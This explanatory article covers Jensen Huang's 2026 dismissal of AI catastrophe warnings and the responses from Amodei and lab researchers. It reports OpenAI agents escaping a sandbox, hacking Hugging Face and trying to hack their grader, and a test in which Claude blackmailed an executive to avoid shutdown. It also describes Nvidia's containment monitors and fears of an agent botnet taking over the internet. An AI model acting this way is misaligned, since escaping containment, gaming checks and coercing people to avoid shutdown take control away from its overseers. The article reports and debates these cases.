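# Jensen Huang's claim that AI warnings are scaring the public

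## What Huang said in July 2026

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that leads the market in chips for artificial intelligence. In an hour-long interview with Axios, a US news outlet, in July 2026, he attacked the way some other AI industry leaders talk about the technology's dangers. He called the predictions that AI will end humanity and that it will destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense". He said that frightening workers and companies away from AI is the greater danger. Some of the people who issue such warnings head companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

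### Nvidia and its customers

Nvidia sells graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are chips that do many simple calculations at once. Huang and his partners founded the company in 1993 to bring three-dimensional graphics to video games. Training an AI model turned out to require much the same arithmetic as drawing a game's images. Huang committed the company to AI early, when, according to the Hoover Institution, "no one else did", and for years Nvidia dominated the market with almost no competition. Fortune (2025) compared its chips to the oil wells of the AI boom.

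Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models. They need computing power both to train models and to run them. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, over weeks or months of calculation on many thousands of chips. Once the model is finished, every answer to every user takes more calculation. AI agents increase the computing power needed to run models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using software and other tools, so a single request can use chips for hours. Google designs its own AI chips, but Nvidia is a major partner and supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

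Ma (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang denies the chip boom will go bust soon* that the biggest cloud companies were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year to AI infrastructure and had begun to borrow for it. Huang told Axios that the industry must grow to five or ten times its size over the next decade. According to Axios' *Nvidia's Huang says no chip bust "for a while"* (2026), Nvidia was by then the world's most valuable public company, worth about $5 trillion. Its sales depend on how many people and firms use AI, so Huang had a commercial reason to want a calmer public, whatever the merits of his case.

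### What AI leaders had been warning of

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known person in the AI industry to warn about the technology. Fortune (2025) listed the public warnings he had made by June of that year. He believes humanity may lose control of AI systems if they become smarter than people. He fears that hostile groups will use advanced AI to make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, possibly long before any machine surpasses human intelligence. He also predicted that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and he urged lawmakers to prepare now.

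Loss of control and the worst kinds of misuse are catastrophic risks, meaning that AI could cause harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including extinction. There is no series of past cases from which to estimate how likely they are. The job forecast concerns a smaller, nearer harm, and people can eventually check it against employment statistics. A person could accept any one of these warnings and reject the others.

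Huang and Amodei had already clashed in public over jobs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025) compared their views and noted that both men expected AI to become smarter than humans soon and to radically change how people work. So Huang agrees with Amodei that AI will be powerful, but disagrees about what it will do to people and how the industry should talk about it.

### The interview in Fort Worth

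Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, recorded the interview on Tuesday 21 July in Fort Worth, Texas, for the video series "Behind the Curtain". The occasion was the opening of a new phase of a plant where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron builds AI systems for Nvidia. Axios began publishing excerpts on 22 July and broadcast the interview on Thursday 23 July.

The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026) reports that Huang thinks the warnings about AI's dangers "have done their job". It says he believes that the general public has now heard about the technology's power, and that industry leaders should speak more carefully because the rhetoric has itself become a problem. All of this is the reporter Pareesa Afreen's paraphrase, not a direct quotation, and Axios' main report of the interview contains no such remark. The phrase therefore doesn't show whether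 Huang meant that the warnings were useful and had succeeded, or only that everybody had heard them by now.

Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* quoted Huang using the phrase "complete nonsense" twice, once for the prediction about extinction and once for the prediction about jobs. "All of the evidence points exactly to the opposite," he added, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'* reported. The Next Web went on to list evidence about employment, citing growing numbers of radiologists, paralegals and manufacturing workers. Huang's sentence ran the two questions together, but figures of that sort bear only on the job forecast, not on whether AI could one day kill everyone.

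Huang also denied that AI would destroy half of American jobs, a larger loss than Amodei had forecast. Amodei spoke of half of entry-level white-collar jobs or, in The News International's version, up to half of white-collar jobs within one to five years. Entry-level office work is only part of American employment, so Huang could be right about the total and Amodei about junior office staff.

Huang's confidence rests on a distinction between a task and a job. A radiologist's task is to read scans, and AI can do much of that. He sees the job as relieving suffering and guiding patients, which remains after software takes over the scans. He argued that hospitals end up wanting more radiologists because each one can then see more patients. But he granted that call-centre work is "very likely to be highly automated", although he expects the judgement around it to stay with people.

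Huang argued that fear is the greater danger, beginning with competition between workers. "Someone who uses AI is going to take your jobs," he told Allen, so a worker whom the warnings scare away from AI loses out to a colleague who uses it. He applied the same reasoning to countries. According to *黄仁勋：未来的世界必然是开源与闭源模型并存* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the interview by Lin Yi of the news site ifeng, Huang's view is that America rose in the industrial age because it was eager for new technology, and that the only way to fall behind now is to leave AI unused.

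That argument works only if the warnings keep people from using AI and the resulting loss outweighs the harm the warnings are about. The second condition depends heavily on Huang's dismissal of catastrophe, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at even a few per cent will not consider slow adoption the greater harm.

"It's fine to warn people," Huang said. "It's absolutely inappropriate to make things up." He had made a similar distinction in March, when he told an audience at Nvidia's technology conference that "warning is good, scaring is less good", as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) reported. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026) also reports that he accepted that AI calls for caution.

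In July, Huang's examples of making things up were talk of the singularity (a supposed point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow), of the world as a computer simulation, and of machine consciousness. Allen had asked why people in Asia are more cheerful about AI, and Huang answered that some people spend too much time on "science fiction outcomes" because it "makes them sound smart". When Allen pressed him on whether he meant other heads of AI companies, he softened the remark and named no one.

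These examples fit poorly with the warnings Huang was answering. The singularity comes closest, since rapid self-improvement is one way people might lose control of AI. Whether we live in a simulation has nothing to do with Amodei's case. The examples include neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks, and Huang accepted the premise of the warnings about cyberattacks. Allen said that Claude Mythos, a restricted-access Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, could break into the systems of banks and intelligence agencies. Huang replied, in 林's translation, that he was surprised anyone found this surprising. An agent that can write software and fix its faults can also find its security holes.

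Huang advised the Trump administration to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, to hear from many scientists, and not to restrict AI because of scenarios that have not come about. When Allen asked whether he feared that the government might overcorrect, he said yes. He also suggested that some companies hoped for regulations that would benefit them. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that in September Huang dismissed recent fears about AI as a way for the cybersecurity industry to drum up work. Huang is himself an unusually influential chief executive, and Axios noted that his good relations with the administration had coincided with policy wins for Nvidia, including permission to resume exports of some AI chips to China.

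### Kimi and the requests to Washington

Much of what Huang wanted from the government that week concerned Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, although Moonshot had not yet put the files online when Huang spoke. It performed nearly as well as the frontier labs' best models and cost far less to use. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* described the reaction as the most intense since January 2025, when DeepSeek, an earlier Chinese model, rattled financial markets. Investors sold shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers, partly because they feared that cheaper and more efficient models would weaken the case for building so many data centres.

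Officials in Washington were alarmed about theft and national security. OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese rivals of copying their models' abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Hours before the interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was examining Chinese models for stolen American technology and could impose sanctions. The next day he threatened sanctions and trade restrictions. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology to develop Kimi, and said it had probably trained its models on Nvidia chips. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that the department was investigating possible export violations involving Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia had business at stake, and Huang was arguing against restrictions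 while officials investigated where its chips had gone.

Huang asked the government to leave the Chinese models alone and said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them. He called it a misconception that a downloaded model gives Beijing a back door, because a company can modify the model and run it in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the model can reach. He said outside researchers can inspect an open model, expose its weaknesses and build defences, and that depending on a single model would give attackers a single target. He also disagreed with investors about the falling share prices, arguing that cheap models bring in new users who need computing power, and that some of them will later pay OpenAI or Anthropic for a more convenient or more capable service. "Free AI should be great for hardware," he said. Distillation did not trouble him much either. He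 called learning from other sources of knowledge "fundamental to intelligence", but allowed that companies should face consequences if they break contracts or violate privacy.

Fear of AI and fear of China came up in the same interview because the labs were pressing Washington on both, and officials were weighing restrictions on both grounds. Huang's answer to both was to let people use the technology and punish particular misconduct.

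When Allen asked whether government intervention might do any good, Huang agreed, in 林's translation, that regulation helps in many industries. But he wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, such as AI services, medicine and self-driving cars, and leave the underlying technology free to advance. He reasoned that the technology can be used for good or bad, so the rules should apply to how it is used.

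That is a smaller concession than it may seem, because a rule about medical applications would cover a hospital's diagnostic software but not a lab training a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Warnings about misuse and loss of control are largely about what such a model could do outside any approved use.

Huang wanted the same freedom for American models as for Chinese ones. He told Axios that Anthropic should offer Mythos as a service to "everyone" and make it safer by testing it and fixing faults fast. He thought holding it back achieved little, since "open models are available anyhow". That argument works only if the open models can do what Mythos does. Where they lag behind it, restricting Mythos gives defenders time to repair their systems. Rapid fixes work for a model that customers reach through Anthropic's own servers, but not for open-weight models like Kimi,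 because the developer cannot repair or recall copies that people have already downloaded.

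## Huang's case that the warnings now do harm

Huang had complained about frightening talk for a year before the Axios interview. He came back to the subject repeatedly in September 2026, when several heads of AI companies called for development to slow down. What began as an objection to other executives' tone had by then become a full argument. Put together from his various interviews, and at its strongest, it runs like this:

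1. People have raised alarms about AI before, and those alarms proved wrong.
2. The present forecasts of catastrophe have no scientific support.
3. Fear has costs now, because it turns workers, students and whole countries away from a technology that would benefit them.
4. Making AI safe is engineering work, and frightening the public does none of that work.
5. So the leaders of AI companies should stop predicting disaster and build safeguards.

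### The premises

Huang supports his claim about past alarms with a list of forecasts that he considers failures. He gave the list on 14 September at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference run by the hosts of the All-In technology podcast. According to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the session, the forecasts were that AI would replace all radiologists within five years, write 90% of code within six to twelve months, and eliminate half of entry-level jobs within six to nine months. One of the hosts added that people had once thought GPT-2 and Llama 3, two older language models, too unsafe to release. Huang's deadline for the jobs forecast is much shorter than the one to five years that news reports attribute to Amodei, which makes the forecast easier to call a failure.

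Huang uses the list to question the forecasters' reliability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, once advised people to stop training radiologists. He now sees a chance of 10% or more that AI will destroy society. Dina reported in *'Don't ship the product'* (2026) that when the journalist Ezra Klein raised that estimate in an interview on 23 September, Huang responded by citing Hinton's advice about radiologists. That advice is a fair reason to distrust Hinton's sense of timing, but it counts for less against his warning about catastrophe, since someone who misjudged hospital staffing could still be right about a different danger.

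Huang told Klein that the 10% figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. Scribner, in *Enough predictions* (2026), pointed out that Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like this amount to a "wild guess". So neither Huang nor Hinton thinks anyone has measured the number. Huang also calls such claims irresponsible.

Huang has added to his list of the harms of fear over time. In July he talked about workers who avoid AI and lose out to colleagues who use it. In September he talked about young people who might skip college because they expect no job afterward, and he told Klein that alarmism was hurting the industry. He called the predictions "hurtful" and, as Ruberry reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (2026), a "distraction". If they are a distraction, they also do harm by drawing people into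 arguments about extinction and away from faults that engineers could fix.

This argument is stronger than a denial of danger because it doesn't require AI to be safe. Someone who worries about AI agents breaking into other people's computers could accept most of it and want more engineers on the problem. The weak point is the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion. Predicting disaster doesn't build safeguards, but it may lead a company to pay for them if it worries its customers, its staff or lawmakers. Huang therefore needs to show that fear doesn't help safety work, or that it makes things worse.

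### How he came to it

In July 2025 Huang objected that "scaring people goes too far". In January 2026, on the technology podcast No Priors, he argued that respected people had done damage with talk of the end of the world, because they were frightening others out of investments that would make AI safer and more useful. If he is right, the warnings undermine the safety they are meant to promote. But the largest cloud companies kept investing heavily in AI infrastructure while the warnings grew louder. Their spending doesn't show how much went to safety, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear was depriving the industry of money.

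In March, at Nvidia's technology conference, Huang distinguished warning people from scaring them. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, recorded just after he gave a keynote that year, covered his frustration with "doomers" and their influence in Washington. "Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe. By then Huang was worried about policy as well as the public mood. In the spring he criticized the character of the forecasters, speaking of a "God complex" among AI leaders.

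Huang's distinction between warning people and scaring them needs a test, and he gave part of one in July when he told Axios that warning people was fine but making things up was not. By that test, someone is scaring people if they invent a disaster, but only warning them if they report what they have observed. In September he had to apply the distinction to a real person.

### The All-In Summit

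Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay proposing a slowdown, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX then endorsed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). People in the industry use the term "pacing" for slowing or staging AI development so that safety work can keep up.

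The All-In hosts asked Huang about this two days later. He credited Coxon with "great courage" and said that companies should take whistleblowers seriously, as Scribner reported in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (2026). Huang admitted that he didn't know what Coxon had seen inside Anthropic, but he rejected Coxon's predictions as unscientific.

Separating observation from prediction makes sense, but it is hard in practice. A researcher who sees a lab struggling to control its systems will naturally ask what happens when those systems become more powerful. The answer is a prediction, and it is the main reason the observation matters to anyone outside the lab.

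### Trump's call and the word "hoax"

Partway through the session, President Trump phoned Huang, who put him on speaker for the audience. The two men were already close. The headline of Boak's *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night". Trump told the audience that neither robots nor AI would be taking over. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said. He added that opposition to AI helped people who didn't want it to succeed, who might be political opponents or might be China.

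News reports differ on how far Huang agreed with this. According to the headline of PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump he agrees*, he agreed that the doomsayers are perpetrating a hoax. Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, also said he agreed with the president. Dina, in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026), says Huang did not adopt the word "hoax".

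The reports quote only a few of Huang's own words from the call, and "hoax" is not among them. He told Trump "you saw through all of that" and "We're not going to let that happen, sir", and promised that everybody would win in "the AI race of America".

Huang's reply, "We're not going to let that happen," is ambiguous. PC Gamer thought he meant a slowdown. *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) places the reply after Trump's remark about political opponents and China, so Huang may have meant that he would not let them get their way. "You saw through all of that" is closer to an endorsement, because people usually see through a deception. Bloomberg read it more mildly and wrote that Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue.

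Huang seems to have backed Trump's dismissal of an AI takeover without calling it a "hoax," as Trump did. He didn't treat every safety concern as fake. At the same event he praised Coxon, called safety vital and argued that there is no need to choose between fast innovation and safety.

### "A 0% chance"

On 18 September, CBS News released an excerpt from an interview in which Huang said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would bring the end of the world. The full interview followed that Sunday. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) quotes him saying that "scaring people is unnecessary" and that the people behind the claims must have hidden motives, though he didn't know what they were. In July he had backed off when Mike Allen of Axios asked whether he meant other heads of AI companies, but two months later he questioned their honesty on national television.

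Zero is also a stronger claim than any Huang had made before. When he calls a forecast unscientific, he means that it lacks evidence, and the true chance could still be high or low, but saying zero is itself a forecast. Dina draws this distinction too, and notes that the labs publish estimates of risk but don't use zero. Huang's figure covers only the years to 2030 and only the end of the world, so he may have meant only that people shouldn't worry about a date. Taken literally, though, his claim needs the kind of evidence that he faults Hinton for lacking.

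"Enough predictions," he told Klein a few days later. But in the same interview he predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. He also said that the world might need a billion times as much computing as before, according to 董's Chinese report on the conversation, *黄仁勋：AI"末日论"太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. So his complaint is about predictions of disaster, and he would have to explain why optimistic ones need less evidence.

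### Safety as engineering

In the Klein interview, which The New York Times published as a podcast, Huang gave his fullest account of what he wants companies to do instead of making predictions. Much of it concerned an incident at OpenAI in which several of the company's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform now owned by Nvidia where developers share AI models.

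Huang began by defining an agent as software that has an objective, makes a plan and works towards the goal, according to 冷眸's *黄仁勋接受纽约时报专访* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. He saw nothing mysterious in several agents working together, because computers have run cooperating processes for decades. Programmers spoke of spawning and killing those processes long before the word "agent" became fashionable. He also disliked the word "relentless", since persistence takes willpower and software has none.

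This is a good answer to people who think AI is becoming conscious, but it does little to address the danger, because a program without a will can still pursue a badly specified goal through someone else's servers, as OpenAI's agents did.

Huang would start with containment, by having engineers test an agent in a sandbox it can't escape. He thinks OpenAI's sandbox failed. Next comes alignment, which he described to Klein as telling the software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. If the developers leave something out, the agent will take the most direct route to its goal, even if that involves a break-in. The company should then test the system and hold it back ("Don't ship the product," he said) until it works safely.

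Klein pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped during an experiment, not from a product it had shipped. Huang replied that a lab in this position should find the root cause, fix it and change its procedures. But if a lab said that no containment could hold, then "we have to shut the labs down", because the harm to humanity would be too great. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) quotes the passage. Huang promised that Nvidia would also close if it ever lost control.

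Huang was prepared to close any lab that couldn't contain its own tests, a drastic position compared with Amodei's call for a slower pace. The difficulty is who decides that a lab has reached that point. On Huang's account, the lab itself would mainly decide, under the threat of civil and perhaps criminal liability. Klein objected to trusting the labs to police themselves.

Huang also wants companies to move people and computing power from capability to verification, which means checking that a system does what it should. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design. He estimated that most AI labs put 80% into making their models more capable. He didn't accuse them of negligence, since for more than a decade they were trying to make AI useful at all, and they are only now turning from research groups into product companies with many users. He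 expects the proportions to flip, and he thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

Chips are an imperfect comparison for AI models. Chip designers can check a circuit against a specification, and they have every reason to be thorough because they can't alter a chip once it is made. An AI model gets its behaviour from training, and nobody has written down everything it should and shouldn't do. Nvidia's 80% shows how much a careful company will devote to checking when it knows what to check for, but not that the same share would make an AI lab safe. In Huang's own description of alignment, an agent goes wrong where its developers forgot to rule something out, which illustrates the difficulty.

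He takes the same approach to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Many researchers fear it could lead people to lose control. Huang told Klein that computing has always worked this way, with engineers using software to design computers that then run the software for designing the next ones. Agents can now save the methods that worked, and developers can train the next model on those records. He accepts that the cycle is getting faster.

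Huang again relies on the release process as a safeguard. He argued that no business can accept underlying software that might change at any moment, so companies will have to test each version before releasing it. According to 董, he added that Nvidia's computing power would never go to systems evaluated without humans. A release process controls what reaches customers, but it doesn't obviously control what happens inside a lab, where a model would be improving itself and where OpenAI's agents got loose.

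Huang said at the All-In Summit, and again to Klein, that AI should have independent safety auditors, much as companies have independent financial auditors. In July he had wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Safety audits go further, because an auditor who examines how a frontier lab tests its models is examining the underlying technology. Huang therefore became more demanding of the labs over the summer, even as he grew more dismissive of the forecasts.

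On 28 September Nvidia released the Open Agent Safety Platform, a product that fits his argument. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, describes its two main parts. OpenShell keeps an agent in an isolated environment and limits its access to files, tools, networks and credentials. Sentry runs on separate Nvidia processors and watches the agent from outside. Nvidia says Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its boundary.

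Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, said the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach if the labs had been using it for their evaluations. Nvidia is judging its own product in hindsight, though the design does address the way OpenAI's agents escaped. The platform mostly helps with containment, and does little to stop someone who downloads a model and deliberately misuses it on a machine without such controls.

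### Whether he contradicts himself

Huang has told the industry to go as fast as it can, but at the All-In Summit on 14 September he also advised labs to stop or slow down "if they feel that their company is out of control". Dina compared this advice with the CBS excerpt and concluded that he had reversed his position within weeks. Dina places the advice in August, but Huang gave it only four days before the excerpt came out.

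Huang's fuller remarks to CBS remove most of the contradiction. "If we're compromising safety, that can't happen," he said, and he wanted the industry to move "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Together with the earlier advice, this amounts to saying that a company may go at full speed only while it is in control.

The rule is consistent, but it doesn't settle much until somebody decides how fast is too fast. Amodei could accept it and argue that the labs are already moving too fast. His real disagreement with Huang is over whether a lab can slow down alone. More than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a letter saying that intense competition discourages any one company from doing so. Huang rejected this, telling Klein that the labs are "companies with agency" and that nobody is forcing them to launch untested products. He said he had never before heard chief executives ask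 for relief from product liability law or antitrust law (which restricts agreements between competitors) so that they could set their own pace.

Huang is right that a lab can hold back its own product, just as a carmaker can hold back an unsafe car. Holding back the car ends the danger from it, but if one lab holds back a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one, the public faces much the same danger and the careful lab has lost business. Huang accepts this kind of reasoning about countries. He told Klein that the United States and China need to cooperate on AI safety because unsafe AI on either side would harm everyone.

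He could answer that American courts can punish either of two American companies for recklessness, while no court has that power over the United States and China. That difference is real, but the argument works much better for harms that a company can pay for afterwards than for the catastrophes that Amodei and Hinton have in mind.

Huang's earlier comparison with cars has the same limit. At a G20 event in September, he said that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and not "hypothetical, theoretical harm". He argued that AI, like cars, could become safer as it advanced. Cars became safer partly because engineers and regulators learned from crashes. People can learn in the same way from an agent that hacks a website, but not from an extinction, so a government that waited for actual harm would act too late to prevent one.

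The rule that a company shouldn't ship what it can't control is also awkward for the open-weight models Huang champions, because their developers can't recall them once they are released. If he applied it strictly, he would ask for more testing before releasing an open-weight model than before releasing a closed one.

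## The replies from those who go on warning and from those who distrust both sides

Huang's case depends on the claim that fear does nothing for safety or harms it. Amodei, some of his current and former staff, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio think warnings win the time and political support that safety work needs. A looser group of academics and journalists distrusts both camps. They think people who predict doom and people who promise abundance both expect too much of AI too soon, and some consider an AI company's warnings a form of advertising.

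### Candour about one's own product

In May 2025, Amodei said that AI companies and the government had to stop "sugar-coating" the job losses he expected (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). Huang answered two weeks later at VivaTech, a trade show in Paris. According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, Huang said Amodei believed that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang wanted companies to build AI where others could see it, not "in a dark room".

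An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and that he had asked for a national transparency standard for all AI developers, including Anthropic, so that the public and lawmakers would know what the models could do and could prepare. This answers the charge that he wanted a monopoly. It also partly answers the "dark room" remark, since the standard would give outsiders information about the models. On jobs, the spokesperson said only that Amodei stood by his position.

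Amodei gave a reason for candour in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay of January 2026. He thinks AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that this much money makes it very hard for a civilization to restrain the technology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) concluded from this that the leaders of AI companies will be tempted to play down risks and hide bad test results. Anthropic disclosed a bad result from one of its own tests, in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive over a supposed affair to avoid a shutdown. On this view, the builders of a technology owe the public an account of its faults because they see them first and have the most to gain from keeping quiet.

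By June 2026 critics were calling the warnings "doom marketing". Amodei told Bloomberg that "the idea that this is cheap marketing is itself cheap marketing", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Job Risks Are Still Real*. In the same interview he said that he always discussed remedies along with the risks, and that three-second clips on social media made his warnings look like a stunt, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). He pointed out that he had spent five pages of the January essay on the difference between tasks and jobs, a difference Huang accuses the forecasters of ignoring.

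In August Amodei agreed with Huang that the public's gloom about AI was a serious problem, but denied that he or any other executive had caused it. He attributed it to a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported his view that people would dismiss an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," Amodei wrote. He thinks that until the companies have such results, being honest about risk won't reduce public trust in them and may increase it.

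At a White House lunch on 29 September, Huang and other tech leaders questioned Dario Amodei about his public warnings, just after the executives had agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, relays this account from the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed people familiar with the exchange.

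Honesty is a good reason for Amodei to say what he believes, but it doesn't show that the belief is true, which is mostly what Huang disputes. Huang also advises him to change his tone. If Amodei thinks his company's products could do enormous harm, a more soothing tone would mean keeping that from the people who buy them and live with them.

### Time to prepare

Amodei thinks the slowness of governments is a reason to warn them early. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Two hobbits want Treebeard to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down, but he takes a day to say hello. In four years, meanwhile, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. If a law takes years and the models change within months, lawmakers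 have to start before the danger is obvious, and somebody has to tell them to.

Employees of the frontier labs applied this reasoning to a slowdown in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, five days after Axios broadcast Huang's interview. According to SmarterX, the letter asks only for American support for international work on the technology and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development means AI doing the work of AI researchers. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

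The signatories wanted the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's statement of support was also conditional. The company said AI research might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that without groundwork, companies and governments would either fail to coordinate when the time came or have to use much worse methods.

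A person who shares Huang's confidence could support building a brake on AI development that nobody may ever need. But governments can misuse a brake, for instance to protect established firms from new ones, and Huang already suspects some companies of hoping for that kind of regulation.

By September, Amodei wanted to pace frontier AI development, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take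 over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Unlike most warnings about AI, that forecast includes a date and a sum. It is still hard to test, because Amodei was describing what such a swarm could do. If the autumn of 2027 passes without a giant botnet, that may be because the labs took better precautions.

Amodei thought the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.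 This reasoning applies to research, but lawmakers could have started on inspection and reporting rules in 2023 without waiting for more capable models.

### The size of the stake

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, and within two days the post had more than 150 million views. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quoted him as writing that the labs would soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything". His complaint was narrower than many of the headlines. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but he didn't call it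 fake.

Coxon expected people to suspect a publicity stunt. The best answer is that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, so he no longer gained anything by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the money is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Cal Newport, a computer scientist and critic of the company, reproduced the post and found it more shocking than the resignation. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*,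 Benton (2026) vouched for Hubinger, Benton's former manager, saying Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before anyone got rich from language models.

Hubinger's figure is only a personal estimate, but the argument for acting on it doesn't need much precision. More than eight billion people are alive. A one-in-ten chance of losing them all is equivalent, on average, to losing over 800 million people, and a one-in-a-hundred chance to losing over 80 million. A precaution that lowered the chance by a single percentage point would therefore save about 80 million lives on average. More generally, a precaution is worth taking if

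Δp × L > C,

where L is the size of the loss, Δp is the amount by which the precaution lowers its probability, and C is what the precaution costs, measured in the same units as L.

The warners tend to stress the size of the loss, L, but their dispute with Huang is mostly over Δp, the amount by which warnings reduce the risk. A 10% risk that nobody can change is no reason to slow down or frighten people, so the case for warning works only if warnings lead to precautions that lower the risk. A standard objection to multiplying small chances by enormous losses is that it seems to justify almost any sacrifice to avoid almost any imaginable disaster. Hubinger can reply that 10% is not a small chance and that OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test, though the first point won't persuade someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million.

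In November, Amodei (2026) addressed the point about Δp in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on the safeguards developers put in, how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Huang would agree with nearly all of this, but he would call it engineering and see no need to talk about extinction.

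Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, made a related complaint that Coxon had left the public unsettled without saying what anyone was supposed to do. Coxon did ask people inside the labs to rethink their work. Others who warn about AI have tried to say what the public can do, and they usually start from the competition between the labs.

### Why they want public pressure

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best for itself by making a choice that leaves both worse off when both make it. A lab that slows down alone loses business, and its rival can take its customers. So both labs keep going, although each would prefer that both slowed down.

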